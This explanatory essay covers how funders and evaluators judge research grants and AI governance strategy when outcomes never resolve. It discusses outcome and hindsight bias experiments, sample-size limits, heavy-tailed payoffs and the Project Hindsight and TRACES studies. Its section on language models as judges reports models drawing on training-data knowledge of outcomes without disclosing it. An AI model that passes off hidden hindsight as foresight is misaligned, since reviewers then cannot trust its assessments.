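# Judging research directions, grants and strategy when outcomes never clearly resolve

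## Why some decisions never get a clear verdict

Foundations, research agencies and governments often have to back one research agenda or strategy and turn down others, and nobody will ever be able to compare the options side by side. A decision is an unresolved choice if no later event settles whether it was right. Psychologists, economists, programme evaluators and forecasters have looked for ways to judge such choices and to find out whether some people or institutions make them better than others.

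Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding work on AI safety in 2015. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who directed its work on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI), explained why the grants were hard to choose. The funder ultimately wanted a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Grants could only pay for progress towards intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation, and Muehlhauser could not tell which of these goals would help. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or they might let states with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave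 too little time to test safeguards.

Open Philanthropy called this doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm "sign uncertainty." An example in the same post shows how it lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 a unit. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, or $50,000 a unit, even though a large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm. In response, the funder put much of its money into research on which goals help, and into training people and building institutions.

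A little over two years later, the matter was still not settled. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed a dozen policy goals, including licences for developing the most capable models, and warned that many experts opposed or supported each one. Within a year, Muehlhauser had moved from weakly favouring subsidies for American chip-making and AI research to weakly opposing them, and thought more analysis might reverse the view again. New analyses prompted the change before any results of the policies had come in. Berger and Oehlsen quoted the 2020 questions again in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* and still reported substantial uncertainty and disagreement among experts. Meanwhile, the sums at stake have grown. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security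 and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

### What stands in the way of a verdict

The results come late. In 2016 the funder gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, so the event that a grant made that year was supposed to influence might have been two decades away. Often there is also no natural date for judging the result. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing on advocacy grants in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, recall the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous when it passed and then gradually unravelled. An evaluator would have given its advocates a higher mark in 1987 than twenty years later.

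Any large result also has many causes. Muehlhauser's model example of successful grantmaking was the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states dismantle their nuclear arsenals. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force that produced a report on the danger of loose Soviet weapons. Ash Carter, the report's lead author, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced the law that year. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. But a footnote in the same post quotes an account by Carter and William Perry, which says that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The foundations may have caused the law, sped it up by some months, or improved a bill that was coming anyway.

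Outcomes can differ for reasons other than the choice one wants to judge, a problem called confounding. Teles and Schmitt compare American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which were long, well-funded and similar in many ways. Congress passed the health law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference, they write, "may have been mainly a function of dumb luck". *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, guidance for evaluating British government policy, ranks comparisons of conditions before and after a decision as weak evidence because many other things could have affected the results in the meantime.

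The effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the decision-maker chosen another option. Evaluators cannot observe the second, which is called the counterfactual. The count of 7,616 warheads comes from the world that had the programme. To credit the programme, an evaluator would also need the count from a world without it. To credit the foundations, they would need a further count, from a world where Nunn and Lugar went ahead without the task force's report. In a medical trial, patients who did not get the drug can stand in for the counterfactual, but a country has only one AI strategy at a time and there is no matching country to compare it with.

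Success in this kind of work is also rare and, when it comes, very large. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was open to projects "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the reasoning with two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. But if the risky grant fails, the funder learns almost nothing about whether it was a good bet, because failure was the most likely result whether the true chance of success was 10% or 1%.

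Even with a complete history, people would still disagree about whether a decision succeeded, because they disagree about what counts as success. The campaign to add an Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution failed, but Teles and Schmitt credit it with changes through the courts that achieved much of what it wanted. They also say that "green jobs" fell short as a policy but partly achieved its supporters' political aims. In AI governance the disagreement goes deeper, because a law could do exactly what its backers intended and they could still be unsure, for the reasons Muehlhauser gave, whether it had made the world safer.

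### Good decisions and good results

Since one result teaches so little, decision analysts separate the quality of a decision, given what the decision-maker knew at the time, from the quality of its outcome. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses poker to explain the difference. The right play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, and a player who always makes it will still lose many hands. Poker players have a scornful word, "resulting", for judging the play by the hand. (Psychologists study the same habit as outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out.)

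The National Academies propose four tests for judging a decision without relying on its outcome. A good decision fits the facts, fits the values of the person or body making it, is workable given the timing and the people who must accept it, and leaves room to change course when new information arrives. These sensible tests catch carelessness, but they are less useful for telling two careful funders apart. Whether tighter regulation lowers the risk of catastrophe is a question of fact, and in 2020 nobody could check the answer. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers from groups their organisation had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found that the models of the day did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The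 studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but two funders could each rely in good faith on a different study, choose opposite policies, and pass all four tests.

According to the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*, consistently better decisions lead on average to consistently better outcomes, so outcomes are evidence of decision quality once there are enough of them. A poker player can disregard one lost hand because there will be thousands more. Some business scholars, whom the National Academies quote, call outcomes irrelevant to the quality of a decision, which seems too strong.

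Forecasters rely on numbers in the same way. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Ten such forecasts with seven hits average 0.21, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

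Some funders now keep records of this sort on their own grants, but the method needs many questions that resolve. A grantmaker can score the forecast "the institute will hire five researchers by June" but may never be able to score "regulation will make AI safer". Even when a question has a clear deadline, a single result is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. A 10% forecast, made in 2016, that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 will score 0.01 if it doesn't and 0.81 if it does (lower is better), but neither result would show that 10% was the wrong number to give in 2016.

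### How long a record has to be

Suppose someone tries to judge funders by results alone, under favorable conditions. Every grant either succeeds or fails, and after ten years everyone agrees which. Funder A's grants succeed 5% of the time and funder B's 10%. How many grants from each would an observer need to see to tell that B is better?

Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give in this form:

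n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of grants from each funder, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.05 and 0.10 in place of the rates:

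n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic* (Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch, 2007) uses the same rates in a hypothetical trial of ankle fractures, where 5% of one group and 10% of the other would need a second operation. With a slightly different version of the formula, it calculates that each group needs 433 patients. A few large hospitals could recruit that many. A funder that makes 40 grants a year would need nearly eleven years to make 430 grants and another ten for the last ones to show results, about two decades in all.

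Shorter records often mislead. If each funder made 40 grants in a single year, A would expect two successes and B four, but A, the worse funder, would tie with B or beat it about one time in four. Smaller differences would take impractically long to detect. Distinguishing a funder with an 8% success rate from one with 10% would require about 3,200 grants from each, or eighty years of grantmaking at the same pace. A single funder comparing two of its own strategies, with 20 grants a year to each, would need more than thirty years to detect even a difference as large as the one between A and B.

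The calculation also assumes that A and B stay the same for all that time, but staff leave and methods become less effective. Teles and Schmitt point out, for example, that flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. By the time the record was long enough to interpret, the funder would have changed. This is in tension with one of Coefficient Giving's principles. It looks for people with strong track records and reports that past performance predicts future results. That may well be true of execution, where a grantee produces something to look at every few months, but hardly anyone has a record long enough to test it for rare, large successes.

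Heavy-tailed payoffs make it even harder to tell which funder is better. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the total, as with personal wealth, where a few fortunes outweigh millions of ordinary savings. The formula above counts successes without weighting them by size. If A's successes are on average three times as valuable as B's, A produces more good per grant (0.15 units against 0.10) even though it succeeds half as often, so an observer who counted successes would pick the wrong funder.

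So the observer has to estimate the average payoff, and with heavy tails averages settle down very slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates how many observations it takes for an average to become as steady as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. For a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the number depends on an exponent that measures how fast large values thin out, and lower exponents mean heavier tails. With an exponent of 3, the average needs 543 observations. With an exponent of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of cases yield 80% of the total, Taleb estimates that it needs more than a billion additional observations. Nobody knows the right exponent for grants in AI governance, or whether a Pareto curve fits them at all. But a funder who expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good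 it does is describing payoffs with a heavy tail.

Teles and Schmitt recommend judging a funder's whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, rather than single grants. This averages out some of the luck, but with tails this heavy, most of the portfolio's return may come from its best grant, so the observer still has to explain a single event. They also propose that evaluators with trained judgment and good contacts assess the advocates themselves. That may be the best a foundation can do, but someone still has to check whether the evaluators' judgment is good.

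### Ways around the obstacles

Researchers and funders have tried a number of partial remedies, each aimed at a different part of the problem:

- Experiments on judges measure how far knowledge of the result distorts the rating of a decision, once a late result does come in.
- Case histories trace a success back through the work that fed it, to sort out its many causes.
- Arguments from the history of a field get round the delay by looking back over decades of results.
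- Proxies, which are early and measurable signs such as citations, patents and milestones, shorten the wait.
- Matched comparisons set funded people or projects beside similar ones with no funding or a different kind, as a stand-in for the rejected option.
- Lotteries among fundable proposals provide a better stand-in, because chance removes the confounding.
- Funders' reviews of their own grants against earlier predictions supply many small results where large successes are few.
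- After-action reviews and inquiries reconstruct what people knew and intended, and so help to separate the decision from its outcome.
- Policy evaluations estimate what would have happened without a law or regulation.
- Scoring methods that need no answer key apply to advice on questions that never resolve, including advice from AI systems.

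## How knowing the result changes the judge: experiments on outcome and hindsight bias

Some outcomes do eventually become clear, and reviewers then judge the original decision knowing how it turned out. Psychologists have found that this knowledge distorts judgment in two ways. Outcome bias, which poker players call "resulting", is judging the quality of a decision by its result. Hindsight bias is believing that what happened was more predictable than it was. A reviewer who accepts that a failed project had a 60% chance of success, but still marks down the funder because it failed, shows only outcome bias. If the reviewer instead says the failure was obvious from the start, that is hindsight bias, and the reviewer may then mark the funder down for missing it.

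### The same decision with two endings

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave people everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and varied only the outcome. In the first of their five studies, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. On average, students rated the decision 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

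| Study | Subjects | What they judged | Average gain from a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | More willing after a win, less after a loss |

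These averages are fairly small, partly because each student in the first four studies saw both endings. In the first study, students gave the two versions the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. When the ratings differed, students rated the successful version higher nearly five times as often as the failed one.

A student might still suspect that the physician knew something that wasn't in the description. The third study dealt with this by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also lowered their rating of the man who took the safe $200, from 15.1 to 9.3, when told that the gamble would have won. A funder who turns down a project that later thrives elsewhere will probably be judged more harshly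 too.

The fifth study is the most striking because the player who lost had made the better choice. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching after a red card is a mild mistake, since the draw suggests that the unknown deck is rich in red. Switching after a black card is right. Yet when the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

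People let outcomes affect how they judge decisions even when they believe they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first study whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still favoured the decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the decisions that turned out well more highly.

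Twenty students is a tiny sample, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, having published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could compare the two versions or repeat an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death when the physician had made the decision, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient had made it. The effect sizes were 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, measured by Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.8 is large. The original effect sizes for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare. The replication also used only one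 scenario.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked how responsible the decision-maker was. They expected people to assign more responsibility for failures, but people assigned more for successes (6.01 out of 7, compared with 5.51 for failures). In this setting, at least, people gave more credit for good luck than blame for bad luck. The difference in responsibility did not explain the difference in ratings.

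Only 44 of the 705 people in the larger study said that the outcome should not count, whereas nearly all of the few students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said so. Most people in the larger study apparently saw nothing wrong with using the result. They may have been defending a rating they had just given, but they may also have been right, as discussed below. The 44 who said the outcome should not count still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so we can't tell from them whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

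### Remembering the past as more predictable

The classic work on hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an obscure historical event or a clinical case, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated, from the information in the account, how likely each ending had been.

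English-speaking students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that Britain had won put it at 57.2%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons across the events and outcomes, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand.

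The ending also changed which facts looked important. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students given no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought Britain had won rated it at 5.78. People explaining why a research programme succeeded also know the outcome, so they may sincerely report that certain early signs mattered when those signs stand out only because of what came later.

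In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed what others who did not know the ending had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. Neither figure differed reliably from the original 10.8. The third experiment is especially relevant to grant reviews because a reviewer who asks what a programme officer should have foreseen is doing much the same task.

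People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. A funder who wants to know what it expected from a grant needs a record written at the time.

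Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In the larger of two close replications, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, also lists two failures, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), both of which also looked at depressive symptoms. Another FORRT entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, covers a 1977 study of how people react to scientific findings, which is closer to judging research. Chen and colleagues replicated that study with 608 people and found d = 0.40.

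Hindsight bias also seems to be less uniform than the textbook account suggests. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations moved 7.2 points towards what had happened, but they rated the outcome as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had beforehand. Subtracting Fischhoff's 10.8 points from a reviewer's estimate would therefore be a mistake, because that average could be wrong for that reviewer and that question, possibly even in direction.

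### When a result is fair evidence

However, as Baron and Hershey themselves point out, learning from outcomes can be rational. A decision-maker often knows things that the judge doesn't, and a good result is some evidence that those things favoured the choice. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle launch ended in disaster can reasonably suspect a bad decision.

How far should one result move a judge? Suppose a decision-maker is equally likely to be good or bad at the job, that a good one's decisions succeed 60% of the time, and that a bad one's succeed 40% of the time. After one success, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this is a good decision-maker:

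(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

So the reviewer's belief that the decision-maker is good should rise from 50% to 60% after a success and fall to 40% after a failure, and only a larger shift is bias. A reviewer who jumps to 80% after one success is acting as if good decision-makers succeeded four times as often as bad ones. With the true rates, three successes would justify only 77%.

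When success is rare, a success is much stronger evidence of a funder's skill than a failure is of its absence. In the earlier comparison, one funder's grants succeed 10% of the time and the other's succeed 5% of the time. If an observer can't tell which of them made a particular grant, a success raises the probability that it came from the better funder from 50% to 67%, while a failure lowers it only to about 49%. A board that loses confidence in a programme officer after one failed long shot is therefore almost certainly overreacting, but some extra confidence after a success is reasonable.

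Private knowledge mostly can't justify the subjects' ratings in these experiments, because Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the decision-maker had none. With a fair roulette wheel, the outcome shouldn't change the rating at all. Some subjects may not have believed what they were told about the physicians, but it's hard to see what a man betting on a roulette wheel could have known.

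Other studies are more open to criticism. In 1992 Hershey and Baron criticised research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that the habit was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a logical fallacy and that researchers could study the habit without deciding whether it was a bias. That may be a fair defence of the research, but a foundation deciding whether to trust its reviewers needs to know whether the habit is a mistake.

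A similar problem arises with hindsight bias, because an outcome can be real evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. The first four draws give two of each, so the chance of blue on the next draw looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which should raise the estimate, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Fischhoff granted that his students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from hearing who had won, and that nobody can say what the right probability was for a unique event. His second and third experiments avoid this difficulty because they asked what people who didn't know the outcome would say. That question has a checkable answer, and having learned something about colonial wars doesn't justify getting it wrong.

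In real cases, how far a result should shift the judgment of a decision depends on how much more often good decisions succeed than bad ones, and nobody has a credible estimate of that for AI governance. So a critic can rarely prove that a particular board overreacted to a result. But an organisation can test its own reviewers by giving two groups the same file with different endings. If the file contains everything the decision-maker knew, any reliable gap between the groups' judgments is bias.

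### Attempts to correct the judge

Telling people to ignore the outcome had little effect in Fischhoff's second experiment, but the order in which they make their judgments may matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged events twice, once with hindsight and once as if they did not know the outcome, in either order. Two weeks later, they all tried again to answer as if they did not know. Those who had made the hindsight judgment last gave the real outcomes a probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had made it first. A review panel could apply this by reconstructing the original uncertainty just before it writes anything down.

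Sezer, Zhang, Gino and Bazerman reported in 2016 that drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating reduced outcome bias. Francesca Gino's other work has faced questions about data integrity. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report who handled the data, her three co-authors say that she took no part in collecting data for any of the 2016 paper's five experiments, and that only Sezer and Zhang had access to the surveys and data files. This is the co-authors' own account, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

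Scientists often recommend preregistration, which means publishing predictions and an analysis plan before seeing the results, as a protection against hindsight bias. Blank and colleagues tested this in 2026 on 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that those who had preregistered found their results no more or less expected afterwards than those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). This is a weak test because the researchers chose whether to preregister and rated their own surprise. A written prediction is still useful because other people can check it, whatever its author later remembers.

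Hiding the result is the surest way to keep it from influencing a judge. Fischhoff's groups that weren't told an outcome show what such judgments look like. A foundation could give outside reviewers the original grant memo, collect their ratings, and only then reveal what happened. Reviewers can't use any legitimate evidence the result provides in their first rating, which is one reason to collect a second rating after the reveal and compare the two. Blinding is impossible when the result is famous or when the judges took part in the events, as in most after-action reviews.

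None of these experiments tested another common-sense remedy, holding people accountable for how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. The closest test is a recent one on language models.

### Language models as judges

Early evidence suggests that using language models to review decisions may not avoid these biases. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight psychology experiments on the models of the time and found that they tended to exaggerate human effects. In one experiment, on hindsight and legal responsibility, knowing the outcome shifted the models' judgments much more than people's.

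Current models vary a great deal in whether bad luck puts them off a sound choice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 of them. Each model read about an earlier run of a routine task, such as sending invoices, in which an agent had used the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future use. A fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run, given that lesson and the full log, which covered at least 180 runs of each tool and left no doubt about which was better.

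When the models had the lesson from the failure in memory, they picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on any of the models. Nakayashiki measured a later choice instead of a rating, so the effect is related to outcome bias but not quite the same.

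The rational reply applies here as well. Half the tasks had a note in the log that failures were independent one-off events. Without that note, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points without the note and 4 with it. Much of the apparent bias may therefore have been a reasonable guess, though the 4-point effect was plainly an error.

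Nakayashiki also tried two remedies. The first told the model writing the lesson to judge the process by asking whether the decision "was sound given only what was known before the outcome", and it lowered the rate of bad switches from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither worked well for every model. Mistral Large 4's rate rose from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first remedy and fell only to 15.2% with the second. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking a model for several estimates does not reduce bias in every case either.

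Hiding the result ought to be easier with a model than with a person, since a new session carries over nothing from the last one. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) reports gains from a form of blinding. But a model's training data may include the result. *HindsightBench* (2026), which audits 15 models for this problem, gives the example of asking a model for trading ideas as if it were September 2008. The model can use what it learned about the crash in training without disclosing it. The paper cites earlier findings that removing company names did not eliminate this advantage, and that AI trading agents lost about half their risk-adjusted returns on dates after their training data ended. An AI system's shrewd assessment of a grant made in 2016 may therefore come from training data about how the grant turned out. A fair test needs a decision whose result came after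 the model's training data ended, and a file that leaves the result out.

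## Tracing successes back to their sources: Project Hindsight and TRACES

An evaluator can take a technology that has clearly succeeded, list the earlier discoveries and inventions it depended on, and ask who paid for each one and why. American agencies did this on a large scale in the 1960s to learn how much public money should go to research aimed at a known problem and how much to undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge without a particular use in mind. The two best-known studies, Project Hindsight and TRACES, reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they traced different things by different rules.

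### Twenty weapons and 710 events

The Defense Department ran Project Hindsight in the mid-1960s, when Congress was questioning what military research had achieved. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft.

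Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with an older one that did a similar job, and looked for science or technology that the older one lacked. They asked the people who had used each novelty where they got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. They called each step that produced new knowledge an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. For example, they traced the cheap gyroscope in the Bullpup air-to-ground missile to the Dart, an anti-tank missile that never went into production. The Dart's designers had needed a gyroscope at a fraction of the usual price.

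In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that the newer weapons were better because they combined many innovations, only 10% of which had existed when the older systems were designed. The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Sherwin and Isenson attributed nearly 95% of the events to a recognised defence need and only 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science.

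These figures were fairly repeatable. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger set included about 90% of the events in the smaller one, and the teams reached essentially the same findings about who had paid for the work, who had done it and what it cost. So if another study disagreed sharply with Hindsight, careless tracing probably wouldn't be the reason.

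### The National Science Foundation's answer

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, responded with TRACES, short for Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute carried out the study and published it in 1968. It traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

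Some of the trails go back to the 1850s. The ferrites trail starts in 1895 with the chemistry of crystals and passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Its events cluster in the 1930s, and it stops in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used ferrites commercially. Across the five cases, about 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, which TRACES defined as work motivated by the search for knowledge without special regard for its application. This research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

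| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What it traced | 20 military systems, mostly improved versions of older ones | Five new civilian innovations |
| How far back | About 1945 for technology, 1935 for some science | As far as the 1850s |
| Where it stopped | The improved system | The first version |
| Share credited to undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

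### How the rules shaped the answers

Hindsight's critics first attacked its time window. In the project's own data, basic research aimed at a specific problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that looks back about 20 years will therefore catch most of the first kind and miss much of the second. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. According to the final report, if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered the recent events.

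The TRACES figures give a rough idea of how much of the gap the 20-year window explains. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission, and discarding everything more than 20 years old leaves about 21 of them. If the other 30 followed the mission-oriented pattern, about 19 of those remain. The non-mission share falls from 70% to roughly half, which is still far above 0.3%, so something else must account for most of the gap.

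The two studies reached different results partly because they counted and classified events differently. Hindsight counted only advances that the older weapon lacked, so it excluded knowledge that both generations used. It also left out education, although more than nine in ten of the contributors for whom it had information held degrees in science or engineering, and the report calls their training a major payoff of undirected research. The studies also defined undirected work differently. Hindsight used the term for work that was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, while TRACES went by the researcher's motive. A physicist following a personal interest inside a navy programme might count as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES. TRACES also let each team classify its own events, which left plenty of room for judgment.

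Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the invention of the transistor counted as much as a better way of welding aluminium. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, defended this choice. He argued that every part of a missile's guidance computer had to improve before the computer would work, and that the transistor would be little use if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries.

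This is a good argument that each advance was necessary, but a funder also needs to know how hard each one would have been to replace. If one laboratory had failed to make a smaller capacitor, another might have managed it a year later, but the transistor had no obvious substitute. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded part of this point, accepting that an event used in several systems must be worth more than an event used in one, and that basic research was comparatively valuable in the few places where it had led directly to useful results.

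The choice of weights can decide the result. Of the 710 events, about 64 (9%) were in science and 646 in technology. If the average science event were worth ten times as much as the average technology one, science would deserve about half the credit instead of 9%. Nobody knows the right multiple, and if a few discoveries account for most of the value, as funders who make risky bets expect, a simple count is likely to be badly wrong. Yet the final report used the count to suggest that, if the only aim was knowledge useful for weapons, a budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology.

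The kind of innovation probably mattered at least as much. Most of Hindsight's systems were improvements on something the military already had, such as the second Minuteman missile, which needed some 50 advances over the first. Engineers improving a working missile mostly need lighter materials, better fuel and smaller parts, whereas the inventors of the first electron microscope depended on the recent discovery that a magnetic coil can focus a beam of electrons much as a glass lens focuses light. Isenson acknowledged that the finding about many small contributions would probably not have held for the first atomic bomb, where a few discoveries in physics provided most of the new capability. TRACES had the opposite slant because it stopped at the first version of each product and left out the later engineering that made the product cheaper or better.

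Both studies reached conclusions that suited their sponsors. The Defense Department found that it had directly paid for 85% of the events behind its weapons, and the National Science Foundation, whose staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers, found that most innovation began with the kind of research it funds. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that the foundation and the White House science office had objected to a draft of Hindsight's first report. The draft had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small", while the published version said that recent science contributed most when it was "oriented".

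None of this suggests that anyone falsified a trail. Most of the rules are defensible, and the Hindsight report states its own unusually openly. But neither agency applied its rules to the other's cases, which would have been the obvious way to find out how much of the disagreement was about research and how much about method.

### Later attempts

The US Army repeated the exercise on a smaller scale between 2004 and 2006. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) summarised the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*. They identified 134 critical events by comparing each weapon with its predecessor, as Hindsight had done. But they used a looser definition than Hindsight's, which included management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine for the tank, and some ideas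 that never went into the finished weapon.

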